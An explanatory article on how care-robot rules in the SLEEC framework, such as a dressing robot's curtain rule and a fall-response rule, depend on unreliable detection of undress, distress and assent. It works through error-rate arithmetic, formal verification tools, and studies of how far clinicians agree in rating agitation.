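# Care-robot rules that depend on detecting distress, consent or undress

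## Care robots and rules that test a person's state

A care robot helps with a person's physical or emotional care. It may fetch and carry, watch for falls, give reminders or help someone get dressed. Human carers follow many unspoken expectations. They ask before they start, close the curtains before they dress someone, and make sure the room is warm enough. A robot does none of this unless its designers provide for it, and one way to do so is to write the expectations as explicit rules.

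In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022), Townsend, Paterson and colleagues proposed a method for writing such rules. They call the results SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. A SLEEC rule has the form "when X then do Y, unless Z". Its conditions are the facts it tests about the person or situation. An "unless" clause, called a defeater, cancels or replaces what the rule would otherwise require. Other groups have since used the method. For example, *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies it to a humanoid robot that supports diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre, and derives nine rules.

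Many of the conditions in care-robot rules are facts about a person, such as whether they are undressed, are highly distressed or have agreed to something. A robot has to infer these facts from cameras, microphones and wearable sensors, and it will sometimes be wrong. How much this matters depends on the rule, how often the robot errs, and whether the rule's words refer to anything definite.

### The dressing robot

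The worked example in Townsend and colleagues is a robot, still under development, that helps someone dress at home. Dressing is its main task, but it also monitors the user's well-being, as a human carer would routinely do. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) models a similar robot and cites a figure of over 80% of people in skilled nursing homes who need help with dressing every day.

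The robot's arms pick up the clothes and handle them close to the user's body, while several cameras track the user's posture and the path of each limb. The user can speak to the robot or use its touch screen, and the robot answers in a synthetic voice. The user's smart watch supplies biometric data and detects falls. The robot can use the home automation system to read the room temperature, switch the lights on or off, and open or close the curtains. It can also call a remote support team by voice or video.

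The plan is also to use this equipment to detect distress. Machine-learning components would look for signs of it in the user's speech patterns and facial expressions. Townsend and colleagues do not name a model or give an error rate. The Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)*, an online description of the same use case, mentions an emotion-recognition system in equally general terms.

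### How the curtain rule came about

The method has five stages, all carried out by people before anyone programs the robot. Carers, clinicians, lawyers, ethicists, developers and users first choose the high-level principles that matter in the setting. For dressing, these include autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. They then find a proxy for each principle that is concrete enough to act on, and match it to what the robot can do. For example, consent or assent is the proxy for autonomy, and the robot uses voice recognition to detect it. The group uses these matches to write simple preliminary rules. In the remaining stages, it asks which other principles a rule might damage, decides which principle weighs more in this setting, and adds defeaters to the rule. It then puts each amended rule through the same checks, because the amendment may cause new problems, and stops when another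 round would add nothing useful.

The curtain rule grew in three steps:

1. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them. This respects the user's autonomy.
2. Open curtains may expose someone who is halfway through dressing. Townsend and colleagues judge privacy the weightier concern here and add the undress defeater: if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells the user why.
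3. Refusal has a cost too. A user whose instruction the robot overrides may become highly distressed or aggravated, and the authors class this psychological harm as severe. So they add the distress defeater: if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all.

The paper scores the undress defeater as good for privacy but bad for autonomy and psychological health, and scores the distress defeater the opposite way on all three. It presents this trade-off as one for stakeholders to negotiate and allows for further defeaters, such as one that lets the robot open the curtains at night when the lights are off, since this wouldn't expose anyone.

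When the user has asked for open curtains, the finished rule requires the following ("calm" covers anything short of highly distressed):

| | Calm | Highly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Open the curtains | Open the curtains |
| Undressed | Keep them closed and explain why | Open the curtains |

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, put the same content into propositional logic. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. Let *o* be the obligation to open the curtains, *n* the obligation not to, and *s* the obligation to say why. The rule is then:

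(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Sensing supplies the values of *a*, *d* and *h*, which determine the robot's obligations. Assadi and Inverardi (2026) reach the same four outcomes with an if-then-else chain in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*. In both versions, the distress defeater is an exception to the undress defeater, so distress does not change the robot's obligations to a dressed user.

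In English, "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" seems to imply that the robot never opens the curtains while the user is undressed. Troquard and colleagues argue that the sentence only suggests this in conversation, and that a later clause can cancel the suggestion without contradiction.

The exceptions are still easy to mix up. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' formal rule, which agrees with the table, the robot opens the curtains within 60 seconds of the request, refuses within 30 seconds if the user is underdressed, and opens them within 60 seconds if the user's distress is above "medium". But in their prose description of the control software, the robot opens the curtains only for a user who is neither underdressed nor highly distressed, and refuses everyone else. It would therefore refuse the highly distressed user whom the distress defeater protects. Their automated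 check found that the software model complied with the rule, so the mistake is probably in the prose.

The distress defeater also does not fully match the reason for it. Townsend and colleagues add it because refusal may distress the user, but it applies only if the user is already distressed. Under the formal semantics of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the robot checks both conditions immediately after the request, picks a response, and then waits for the next request. If a calm, undressed user panics after hearing a refusal, they would have to ask again before the defeater could apply. A human carer would presumably respond to the panic without a second request.

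### What the robot can supposedly perceive

Townsend and colleagues describe their work as a "proof of concept" that sets aside many questions of feasibility. They also say that people can base rules only on capabilities the robot has, so there can be no rule about emotions for a robot that cannot recognise them.

The curtain rule fits this limit poorly. In the paper's list of components, the cameras estimate posture and limb movement and assess health, and the watch assesses health and detects falls. The list includes neither undress nor distress, unless "health assessment" covers distress. The distress detector appears only in the general description of the robot, and the authors describe no undress detector. They do allow that a rule may prompt engineers to add a capability, so perhaps the fairest reading is that the curtain rule creates a need for two detectors whose accuracy someone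 still has to establish.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a home robot that must call emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, but must not call if the person does not assent. A formal check of the rules showed that the robot would never call for help for an unconscious person, who cannot assent. This would have happened even with perfect sensors, because the rule treated silence as refusal. The repaired rule prohibits the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a way to detect responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and using a deep-learning system to check for a reply. The repair fixes the original flaw, but the robot could now misjudge whether the person is responsive.

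The formal language for SLEEC rules has few ways to represent such misjudgement. Getir Yaman and colleagues treat a condition such as distress as a "measure", a query "whose answer is always immediately available". They acknowledge that some answers, such as a thermometer reading, are nearly certain, whereas a robot can only infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. But the language handles both in the same way, and a yes-or-no measure has no value for "cannot tell".

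### Misreading, vagueness and disagreement

Suppose the robot keeps the curtains shut while the user is crying. Three different problems can look like unreliable perception here, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The simplest problem is misreading, where the detector gets a plain fact about the person wrong. The software might report a bare chest when the user is wearing a skin-coloured top, or distress when the user's heart is racing after a struggle with a sleeve. Anyone in the room could correct the error. Better cameras, more training data or a second sensor may help.

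The word "undressed" is vague because it has no sharp boundary. Someone can know exactly what a man has on, such as a dressing gown or a vest and underpants, and still not know whether he counts as undressed. Assadi and Inverardi call "highly distressed" inherently vague, and they note that what counts as dressed varies with personal preference and culture. The imaginary user in their example sets her own threshold for being dressed, which a nightgown meets and a hat with one sock does not. They then turn to fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

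A more common remedy is to set a cutoff. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, did this when they turned 146 plain-language requirements for a dressing robot into formal ones. They spent about ten hours with an expert on robot dressing to settle unclear phrases. In one requirement, "timely" became 30 seconds, and in another, a "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers come from the expert's experience of laboratory dressing experiments, and a different expert might have chosen 20 seconds or 0.99. Such numbers are useful because engineers can check a design against them, but they don't improve the robot's sensing.

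People can still disagree about whether someone is distressed when they see the same facts and the word is clear enough. A nurse and a daughter may watch the same man shout and push a sleeve away. The nurse judges him highly distressed, while the daughter says he has grumbled about clothes all his life and is fine. Both have judged carefully, and both think the case is clear. More camera footage won't settle the disagreement, and neither will a numerical threshold, because they would score him differently. Somebody has to decide whose judgement counts, or what the robot should do while they disagree.

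Townsend and colleagues expect stakeholders to disagree, and advise them to identify the cases that cannot be resolved and form a policy for each. Calinescu and colleagues list differing interpretations of norms among the open challenges. Both mean disagreement about what the robot should do. The nurse and the daughter might agree about that and still disagree about the man's state, and the elicitation method has no step for settling that disagreement.

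In practice the three problems overlap. Developers usually train and score a distress detector against human judgements. If the judges disagree, some of the detector's apparent errors are cases where it matches one competent person and not another. If the word "distress" is vague, the judges will have drawn the line in different places. A reader can't use the detector's accuracy figure to distinguish these possibilities without also knowing how much people agree with each other.

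### Terms for errors

Misreadings are the easiest of the three to count, and the vocabulary for counting them is standard.

- A false alarm is a report of a condition that does not hold. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast gives one.
- A miss is a failure to report a condition that does hold, as when the smoke alarm stays silent while a sofa smoulders.
- The base rate is how often a condition holds in the situations where the rule is tested. In a town where one day in ten is wet, the base rate of rain is 10%.
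- Predictive value is the share of a detector's positive reports that are correct. Airport metal detectors mostly beep at belts and keys, so as weapon detectors they have a very low predictive value, even if no gun ever gets past them.
- A confusion matrix is a table of how often each true state is classified as each possible state. Here is one for an email filter that has sorted 100 messages:

| | Sent to junk | Left in inbox |
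|---|---|---|
| Spam | 18 | 2 |
| Genuine | 4 | 76 |

The filter has made two misses and four false alarms. The base rate of spam is 20%, and the predictive value of "junk" is 18 out of 22, or about 82%. If only 20 of 1,000 messages were spam, the same filter would still catch 18 of them, but at the same rate of false alarms it would also junk 49 genuine messages. The lower base rate alone would reduce the predictive value to about 27%.

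The curtain rule should be assessed using the base rates of undress and distress at the moment when users ask for open curtains. A robot that dresses people will meet undressed users far more often than one that serves tea in a day room. Distress affects the rule's outcome only when the user is undressed, and a user who asks again after a refusal is probably distressed more often than the same person at lunch. A predictive value from a laboratory or a general ward therefore does not apply to these moments, even if the detector performs equally well.

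## Logical analysis of how a wrong classification changes what a rule does

A rule's error rate can differ from that of the detector it uses. The curtain rule combines two classifications and keeps the curtains closed only when the user is classified as undressed and not highly distressed. The other three combinations open them. If the user is in fact undressed and not highly distressed, any misclassification opens the curtains. For any other user, a misclassification changes the outcome only if it produces the combination that keeps the curtains closed.

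### From wrong reports to wrong actions

Suppose the undress detector misses 5% of undressed users and gives a false alarm for 5% of dressed ones. Suppose the distress detector misses 20% of highly distressed users and gives a false alarm for 10% of calm ones. These rates are illustrative and do not come from any real device. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that a mistake about clothing makes a mistake about distress neither more nor less likely. When the user asks for open curtains, the robot then goes wrong this often:

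| True state | Rule requires | Chance that the robot does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | Open | 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% |
| Dressed, highly distressed | Open | 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% |
| Undressed, calm | Keep closed | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5% |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Open | 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% |

The robot can expose a calm, undressed user in two ways. The undress detector may miss that the user is undressed (5%). Or it may detect this correctly (95%), but a false alarm from the distress detector (10%) then triggers the distress defeater. The total probability is 14.5%, nearly three times the undress detector's own error rate. Most of it comes from the distress detector, so even a perfect undress detector would only reduce it to 10%.

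The robot wrongly refuses a highly distressed, undressed user when it detects the undress but misses the distress, which happens 19% of the time.

### How often a report of distress is correct

Now suppose that 5% of the undressed users who ask for open curtains are highly distressed. Out of 1,000 such users, 50 are distressed, and the detector reports 40 of them. It also reports 95 of the 950 calm users. Only 40 of its 135 reports are correct, a predictive value of about 30%. For half of the reports to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4%.

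It is worth asking whether a robot with these detectors would do better without the distress defeater. For the same 1,000 users, the approximate numbers of errors are:

| | Calm user exposed | Distressed user refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without the distress defeater | 48 | 48 |
| With the distress defeater | 138 | 10 |

The defeater prevents about 38 wrong refusals and causes about 90 wrong exposures. With these detectors, it reduces total errors only if more than one in nine undressed requesters are highly distressed (0.80*p* > 0.10(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate). Comparing totals in this way assumes that the two errors are equally bad, which is an ethical judgement.

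### Errors that cancel and errors with a common cause

Sometimes two mistakes produce the right action. If a man is undressed and highly distressed and the robot misses both facts, it classifies him as dressed and calm and opens the curtains, which is what the rule requires. This happens in 1% of such cases (0.05 × 0.20), so the robot wrongly refuses 19% of these users even though the distress detector misses 20% of them. Replacing the undress detector with a perfect one would raise wrong refusals to 20%. A developer who checks only whether the curtains ended up in the right position would count the double mistake as a success.

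In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a dim room could obscure both the user's clothing and face from the camera. For a single request, this makes little difference. The chance of exposing a calm, undressed user is 14.5% with independent errors, falls to 10% if the two detectors fail together as often as their error rates allow, and rises to 15% if they never fail together. The chance of wrongly refusing a distressed, undressed user stays between 15% and 20%.

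A bigger worry is that error rates may be different for undressed people. Someone halfway into a jumper may have a covered face, a raised heart rate and a strained voice. If the distress detector's false alarm rate doubles to 20% in that situation, the chance of wrongly opening the curtains rises to 24%. The average rate over a whole day could fail to show this increase at all.

### Repeated tests and old readings

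If a robot tests a calm user for distress ten times, with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. How much this matters depends on when the robot tests and what it does with the results. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), as in the work of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the robot reads the conditions only when a request arrives. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps re-evaluating the conditions but acts on whichever clause is active when a request arrives. In both designs, a false alarm that clears before the next request has no effect.

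The chance of at least one false alarm rises each time the user asks again. With the illustrative rates, a calm, undressed user who asks three times has a 37% chance of exposure, and one who asks ten times has a 79% chance. The chance would rise in the same way if engineers made the robot recheck after a refusal and act on the first report of distress.

Repeating a test is a good way to catch distress that a single test misses. The chance that all ten tests miss a distressed person is about one in ten million. A robot could also wait until at least six of ten tests detect distress, which would cut false alarms to about one in 7,000 and misses to about 3%.

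All of these figures hold only if the errors are independent from one test to the next, and for the same user they probably aren't. A detector with a 10% false alarm rate might misread every calm user one time in ten, or it might misread one calm user in ten every time, perhaps because of a habitual frown or a hoarse voice. The average rate is the same in both cases, but in the second all the errors fall on the same few households, and testing a user ten times gives the same result as testing once.

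A single reading can also go out of date. Feng and colleagues use a version of the curtain rule that gives the robot 30 minutes to open the curtains if the user is not underdressed at the time of the request. If the user takes off a shirt five minutes later, the robot still has to open them. A robot that helps with dressing might remove the shirt itself. Calinescu and colleagues list how often to refresh such readings as an open engineering problem, since consent may hold for days or weeks while a robot's sensors run in fractions of a second.

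### When refusal causes the distress

Townsend and colleagues meant the distress defeater for users who become upset when the robot refuses a request, so a refusal can lead to its own reversal. If the robot refuses to open the curtains for a calm, undressed user, and the user becomes distressed and asks again, the robot opens them.

The loop can occur even when no detector makes an error. Suppose every refused user asks again, and refusal makes 30% of them highly distressed (also an invented figure). With perfect detectors, the robot then opens the curtains on 30% of the users whose privacy it protected at the first request, and it follows the rule both times. With the illustrative error rates, the robot opens the curtains on 14.5% of calm, undressed users at the first request and about another 29% at the second, or 44% in all.

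The stakeholders wanted some of those second openings because they judged distress to be worse than exposure. But the undress defeater then protects only people who take a refusal calmly, and users might learn that they can override a refusal by shouting.

The loop also changes the detector's predictive value. The same detector's distress reports are more trustworthy at the second request because the robot has upset more people by then, and the base rate of distress is 30%. About 77% of the reports are correct, up from 30% at the first request.

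For a dressed user, the loop can undo an error. If the robot wrongly classifies her as undressed, it refuses to open the curtains and tells her that it can't do so while she is undressed. This explanation is false and probably irritating. If she becomes distressed enough and asks again, the distress defeater applies and the robot opens the curtains, as it should have done at first.

### Missing reports

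A detector may also report nothing, for example because a towel covers the camera or the watch is on the bedside table. The robot's response can then depend on a seemingly harmless programming detail.

In Troquard and colleagues' logical formula, missing information does not always matter. If the robot knows that the user has asked and is highly distressed, it must open the curtains whether or not the user is dressed. If it knows that the user has asked and is calm, but has no information about clothing, the formula does not determine whether it should open them or refuse.

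The same authors also implement the rule in two logic-programming languages, Prolog and Answer Set Programming. Both programs use negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot derive it. The programs store the facts "dressed" and "highly distressed", so a user with no clothing report counts as undressed, and a user with no distress report counts as calm. If both sensors fail, the robot keeps the curtains closed. Had the programmers stored "undressed" instead of "dressed", the same failure would open them. Storing "dressed" may well be safer, but the paper presents the choice as a matter of encoding and does not discuss sensor failure.

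### Two readings of "unless"

Casadei and colleagues' version of the curtain rule adds a warning. If the user is distressed, the robot warns the user and opens the curtains. An ambiguity that made no difference in the original rule now matters.

On the nested reading, the distress clause is an exception to the undress clause, so it applies only to undressed users. Troquard and colleagues bracket the rule this way, although they mention the alternative in a footnote. On the other reading, the last clause whose condition holds wins, whatever the earlier conditions were. Feng and colleagues adopt this one: in their language, "A unless B unless C" means "(A unless B) unless C". Calinescu and colleagues likewise let the outermost true defeater decide the response. The readings differ in one row:

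| Reported state | Nested reading | Last clause wins |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | Open | Open |
| Dressed, distressed | Open | Warn and open |
| Undressed, calm | Refuse and explain | Refuse and explain |
| Undressed, distressed | Warn and open | Warn and open |

In the original rule, the distress clause and the default both just open the curtains, so the second row would be the same under either reading.

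The two readings differ in how often a false alarm reaches the user. If the last clause takes precedence, every false report of distress produces a warning, so at the illustrative error rates a dressed, calm user gets a warning on 10% of requests. On the nested reading, a false report of distress produces a warning only if the robot also mistakes the user for undressed, which lowers the figure to 0.5%.

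Casadei and colleagues give both readings. They write that the active clause is the last one whose condition holds, but their formula also requires all the earlier conditions to hold, which is the nested reading. A robot would warn dressed users if programmed from their prose, but not if programmed from the formula.

Assadi and Inverardi chose their if-then-else chain because they object to any use of "unless" as a logical connective. The chain first checks whether the user is dressed, so a warning in its last branch would reach only undressed users. But their general template puts the rule's original trigger in the first branch. Applied literally to the curtain rule, it would open the curtains whenever the user asked, without checking the defeaters. Their curtain example avoids this because they rearranged the conditions by hand.

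Neither reading suits every rule. A warning about exposure makes sense only for someone undressed, which favours nesting. If the last clause were "unless there is a fire, in which case call for help", it would need to apply to dressed people too. It is probably safest to write each condition out in full, as in "if the user is undressed and highly distressed".

A bare "unless" is also risky because it does not forbid anything. If the user is underdressed, "Open the curtains unless the user is underdressed" releases the robot from its duty to open them but still allows it to. Feng and colleagues use a rule of this form as an example of failing to prevent a privacy violation. In their semantics, even an explicit prohibition, such as "not open the curtains within 30 minutes", expires when the time is up.

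### The ALMI robot's fall rule

The rule about calling for help after a fall comes from ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction), a research project that prototyped a home robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose the project's two use cases, which were help with cooking pasta and a response to falls or fire.

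The original rule treated an unconscious person like someone who refuses help, and the repair added a test of whether the person is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues also shortened the ban on calling:

| Person on the floor | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes | Call | Call |
| Says no | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Is unresponsive | No call for 4 minutes | Call |

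The shorter ban also avoids a separate conflict with the rule that the robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm goes off soon after a fall and the person has not assented, a longer ban could forbid the call that the alarm rule requires. A one-minute ban always leaves time to call. However, it protects someone who clearly refuses help for only a minute, after which the fall rule neither requires nor forbids the call.

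The robot would infer both responsiveness and assent from what the person says. If the microphone misses the reply, the person seems neither responsive nor assenting, so the robot calls. If the reply was "yes, please", the two errors cancel and the robot makes the call the person wanted. If it was "no, leave me alone", the robot calls against the person's wishes, which the original rule would have prevented.

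The more dangerous mistake is detecting a reply when the person gave none. For example, the software may mistake a voice from a television for that of an unconscious man lying nearby. The robot then treats him as responsive but not having assented, so the rule forbids it to call during the first minute and doesn't require it to call afterwards. If this happened with 5% of unconscious people, the repaired rule would fail 5% of them, whereas the original failed all of them. The repair is clearly worth making, but its value depends on the detector's accuracy, which the authors do not report.

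The repair could also easily be lost when the rule is implemented in software. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail that enforces the new rule by preventing the emergency call unless the person assents, except when something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, applies. This description omits the condition that the person is responsive, so taken literally, the guardrail would again block the call for an unconscious person. The description is probably just a loose summary, since the formal rule is correct.

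### What formal checking proves

LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool whose method exposed the fault in the fall rule, analyses a whole set of rules at once. It translates them into first-order logic and uses a solver to look for a possible history of events, called a trace, that obeys all of them. A trace lists what happens at each moment, together with the time and a value for every condition. Feng and colleagues define the main faults in terms of the set of traces that the rules permit:

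- A rule is in conflict if triggering it leads to a violation of some rule, either always (a vacuous conflict) or in particular circumstances (a situational conflict).
- A rule is redundant if removing it permits no new traces.
- The rules are over-restrictive if no permitted trace contains some behaviour that the system needs.
- The rules are insufficient if at least one permitted trace contains some behaviour that the system should avoid.

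The original fall rule was over-restrictive because no permitted trace contained a call for an unresponsive person. People have to supply the wanted and unwanted behaviours, so the tool could not have found this fault unless someone had thought of an unresponsive person.

These checks find many mistakes. In nine case studies, Feng and colleagues worked with ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others on 233 rules and found 62 problems. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues applied LEGOS-SLEEC to a network of wearable health sensors. The tool found a fault that perfect sensors would not have removed. If a patient cut back their consent during outdoor monitoring, one rule required the monitoring to continue and another forbade it.

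SLEEC-TK, a second toolkit, translates rules into tock-CSP, a formal language for processes that run in time, and uses the model checker FDR to look for pairs of rules that conflict or duplicate each other. It can also check whether a model of the robot's control software obeys the rules, which is called conformance. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a robot that finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall. The tool returns a trace in which the robot calls for help too late. In that trace the person assents, and the robot's reading of their assent is taken as given.

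*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) notes that people without technical training find the traces from SLEEC-TK's checks hard to interpret. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of their tool that leaves out irrelevant condition values. For a conflict in the ALMI rules, the new version showed three values instead of fifteen. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved problems faster with it, but the evidence is thin because there were only four participants and they worked on different cases with each version.

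Both tools can prove that the rules are consistent with each other and that the modelled software responds correctly to the conditions reported to it, but they do not test whether those reports are true. Calinescu and colleagues state that the rules do not constrain how a robot learns about its surroundings. A robot that reported every undressed user as dressed and opened the curtains each time would pass the conformance check.

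Engineers could include some perception errors in the analysis by giving each condition two variables, one for whether it is true and one for whether the perception system reports it. They could then check whether the rules allow the robot to open the curtains when a calm user is actually undressed. The answer would be yes unless they also assumed that the reports were always right. The tool would produce a trace showing one way this could happen, but they would need error rates and probabilistic verification to learn how often it happens.

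## Studies of how far clinicians and carers agree about agitation and distress

A distress detector's published error rates are only as reliable as the human judgements, called reference labels, that its output is compared with. People usually make these judgements by watching a resident or a recording.

The clinical research closest to the curtain rule's "highly distressed" is about agitation, which means observable behaviour that is restless or verbally or physically aggressive. Clinicians rate it mostly in people with dementia. An agitated person may be distressed, but people can also pace contentedly or be miserable while sitting still.

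### How clinicians rate agitation

*Instruction Manual for the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory (CMAI)* (Cohen-Mansfield, 1991) describes one of the most widely used scales. The CMAI lists 29 behaviours, including hitting, pacing, screaming, complaining and hoarding. A carer rates how often the resident did each one in the past two weeks, from 1 (never) to 7 (several times an hour). The ratings usually come from a 20-minute interview with a member of the nursing staff.

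The manual defines agitation as inappropriate activity that an outside observer does not judge to result directly from the person's needs or confusion. But Cohen-Mansfield tells raters not to judge whether a behaviour has an explanation. A carer would therefore record the shouting of a resident who wants the curtains open, even though the definition arguably excludes it. Leaving out causes probably makes the ratings more consistent, but it also makes them less informative about what the resident feels.

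One of the 29 items on the CMAI is inappropriate dressing or disrobing, such as taking off clothes in public. A developer who used CMAI ratings as labels for distress would therefore count some undressing as distress, and the curtain rule's two conditions would no longer be separate.

*Healthcare resource utilisation and costs of agitation in people with dementia*, which deals with care homes in England, adds up the 29 ratings and gives a total above 45 as the usual threshold for clinically significant agitation. Cohen-Mansfield advises against using a total because the behaviours are so varied. A resident who hits people and screams several times an hour, but does nothing else on the list, scores 41, while one who does 17 of the listed things less than once a week scores 46. Under Cohen-Mansfield's criteria, a single aggressive behaviour several times a week is enough to class someone as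 agitated.

The Neuropsychiatric Inventory (NPI) covers a wider range of symptoms. The instructions for its nursing-home version, *Neuropsychiatric Inventory* (2016), list ten areas of behaviour and two further changes, in sleep and appetite. Agitation and aggression share one area, while anxiety and depression each have their own. Kratzer, Scheel-Barteit and colleagues (2023) explain in *Agitation and aggression in people living with dementia and mild cognitive impairment* that a carer rates each symptom for frequency (0 to 4) and severity (0 to 3) and multiplies the two. *Assessment of neuropsychiatric symptoms in dementia* describes a later version for clinicians, who combine the carer's report with an interview and direct observation, and consider the past month.

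The International Psychogeriatric Association has also published a consensus definition, which Cesana, Poptsi and colleagues (2023) summarise in *A Confirmatory and an Exploratory Factor Analysis of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory*. The person must have dementia or another cognitive impairment. For at least two weeks, they must have shown excessive movement, verbal aggression or physical aggression associated with emotional distress. The behaviour must seriously impair their relationships, social life or daily activities, and not be caused solely by another condition. Unlike the CMAI, this definition includes distress, but because of the two-week requirement it would not cover someone who becomes frantic for the first time when a robot keeps the curtains shut.

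### Agreement about behaviour

Two raters who both say "calm" most of the time will often agree by luck. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

O'Connor, Eppingstall and colleagues (2013) report an average kappa of 0.98 for agreement in *A randomized, controlled cross-over trial of dermally-applied lavender (Lavandula angustifolia) oil*. They studied 64 nursing home residents in Melbourne and chose one physical behaviour to track for each, which was pacing for 55 of them. An observer recorded, minute by minute, whether the behaviour was present.

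This rating task was about as easy as one could design. The kappa also comes from five training sessions, and the team chose physical behaviours partly because they are easier to measure than verbal ones. The observers avoided times when residents were receiving personal care, which is when a dressing robot would be used.

Cohen-Mansfield reports average agreement on the CMAI of 92%, 92% and 88% in three nursing-home units with 16, 23 and 31 residents. These figures count two ratings as agreeing if they differ by no more than one point, such as "never" and "less than once a week". They are also not corrected for chance, which matters because many of the behaviours are rare. Cesana and colleagues found that nine of the 29 behaviours each occurred in fewer than 10% of their 505 patients. If two raters each picked 90% of residents at random and rated them 1 or 2, they would "agree" on at least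 81% of all residents. For the 14-item short form, the manual reports 82% exact agreement and 93% agreement with the one-point allowance.

Agreement was weaker when physicians and certified nurses in five nursing homes assessed 105 residents with dementia. Correlations between observers ranged from −0.10 to 0.72 for the CMAI and from 0.14 to 0.70 for the nursing-home NPI, so for at least one CMAI behaviour, one observer's rating did not predict the other's. The CMAI total was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.89 between ratings two weeks apart, but it had to change by 8 points before the change was likely to be real.

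Carers' recollections also differ from what observers see. *Assessment of agitation in elderly patients with dementia* (Cohen-Mansfield and Libin, 2004) compared carers' CMAI ratings with direct observation of the same behaviours. The two correlated significantly, and Cohen-Mansfield and Libin concluded that carers can reach "moderate agreement" with observation if both the carers and the scale are good.

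Ferri, Carannante and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion Assessment Protocol*, tested an Italian version of a checklist for confusion on 42 patients with severe brain injuries at a hospital in Rome. Speech therapists with at least ten years' experience gave a yes-or-no verdict on agitation. Two of them assessed each patient within six hours, neither knowing the other's result, and one repeated the assessment the next day. For agitation, kappa was 0.63 between raters and 0.55 for the same rater on different days. The patients' mean age was 52, so the results may not carry over to people with dementia.

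These figures are far lower than 0.98, partly because of the sample. Each rater classed about nine in ten patients as agitated, so they would have agreed about 81% of the time by chance. The published rates imply that they disagreed about only three of the 42 patients. But they agreed on only three of the six patients whom at least one of them classed as not agitated. The rater who repeated the assessment changed the verdict on about four patients, so the difference between 0.63 and 0.55 amounts to a single patient. Ferri and colleagues think the changed verdicts mostly reflect the patients' fluctuating condition, which seems plausible.

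People can also agree on a score and disagree about its importance. In *Physician and professional caregiver perspectives on meaningful change to agitation behaviors*, Smith, Talon and colleagues (2025) showed physicians and professional carers descriptions of patients whose CMAI totals had fallen. All of them considered a fall of 14 points or more meaningful, while 8 of 13 physicians and 7 of 13 carers considered a fall of 5 points meaningful. Two of its authors work for drug companies, which benefit if small improvements count. Still, the split suggests that a numerical scale would not settle where "highly distressed" begins.

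### Cronbach's alpha and agreement between raters

Papers on these scales often report Cronbach's alpha, which is easy to mistake for a measure of agreement between raters. It measures internal consistency, meaning how far the items on a scale rise and fall together from one patient to the next. For a scale with *k* items:

alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

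A single rater's forms are enough to calculate Cronbach's alpha. Suppose a nurse gives high ratings on every item to residents she finds difficult and low ratings to her favourites. Her forms will have a high alpha even if a colleague would have given the same residents opposite ratings.

Pedersen, Andersen and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Music on Agitation in Dementia*, give "interrater reliability (Cronbach's alpha)" as 0.82 to 0.93 for the CMAI and 0.96 for BEHAVE-AD, another dementia scale. Alpha can measure consistency between raters if the formula treats raters as items. Pedersen and colleagues do not say whether it was calculated this way, so these figures can't be taken as evidence of agreement without checking the original studies.

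Other papers label alpha correctly but don't test agreement between raters. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability and Validity of a Chinese Version of the Cohen–Mansfield Agitation Inventory*, call their 14-item version reliable because it has an alpha of 0.874 and a correlation of 0.902 between ratings two weeks apart. Kratzer and colleagues rely on an alpha of 0.85 for a German version, which nursing staff completed for 341 residents. Scores on either version could still depend on which nurse filled in the form.

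### Agreement about feelings

Wood, Cummings and colleagues (2000), in *The Use of the Neuropsychiatric Inventory in Nursing Home Residents*, compared nursing staff's ratings on the inventory with researchers' observations. The correlations were moderate for most symptoms, including agitation, but not significant for anxiety. Licensed nurses' ratings were consistently closer to the researchers' than nurses' aides' ratings were, although aides typically provide more of the hands-on care.

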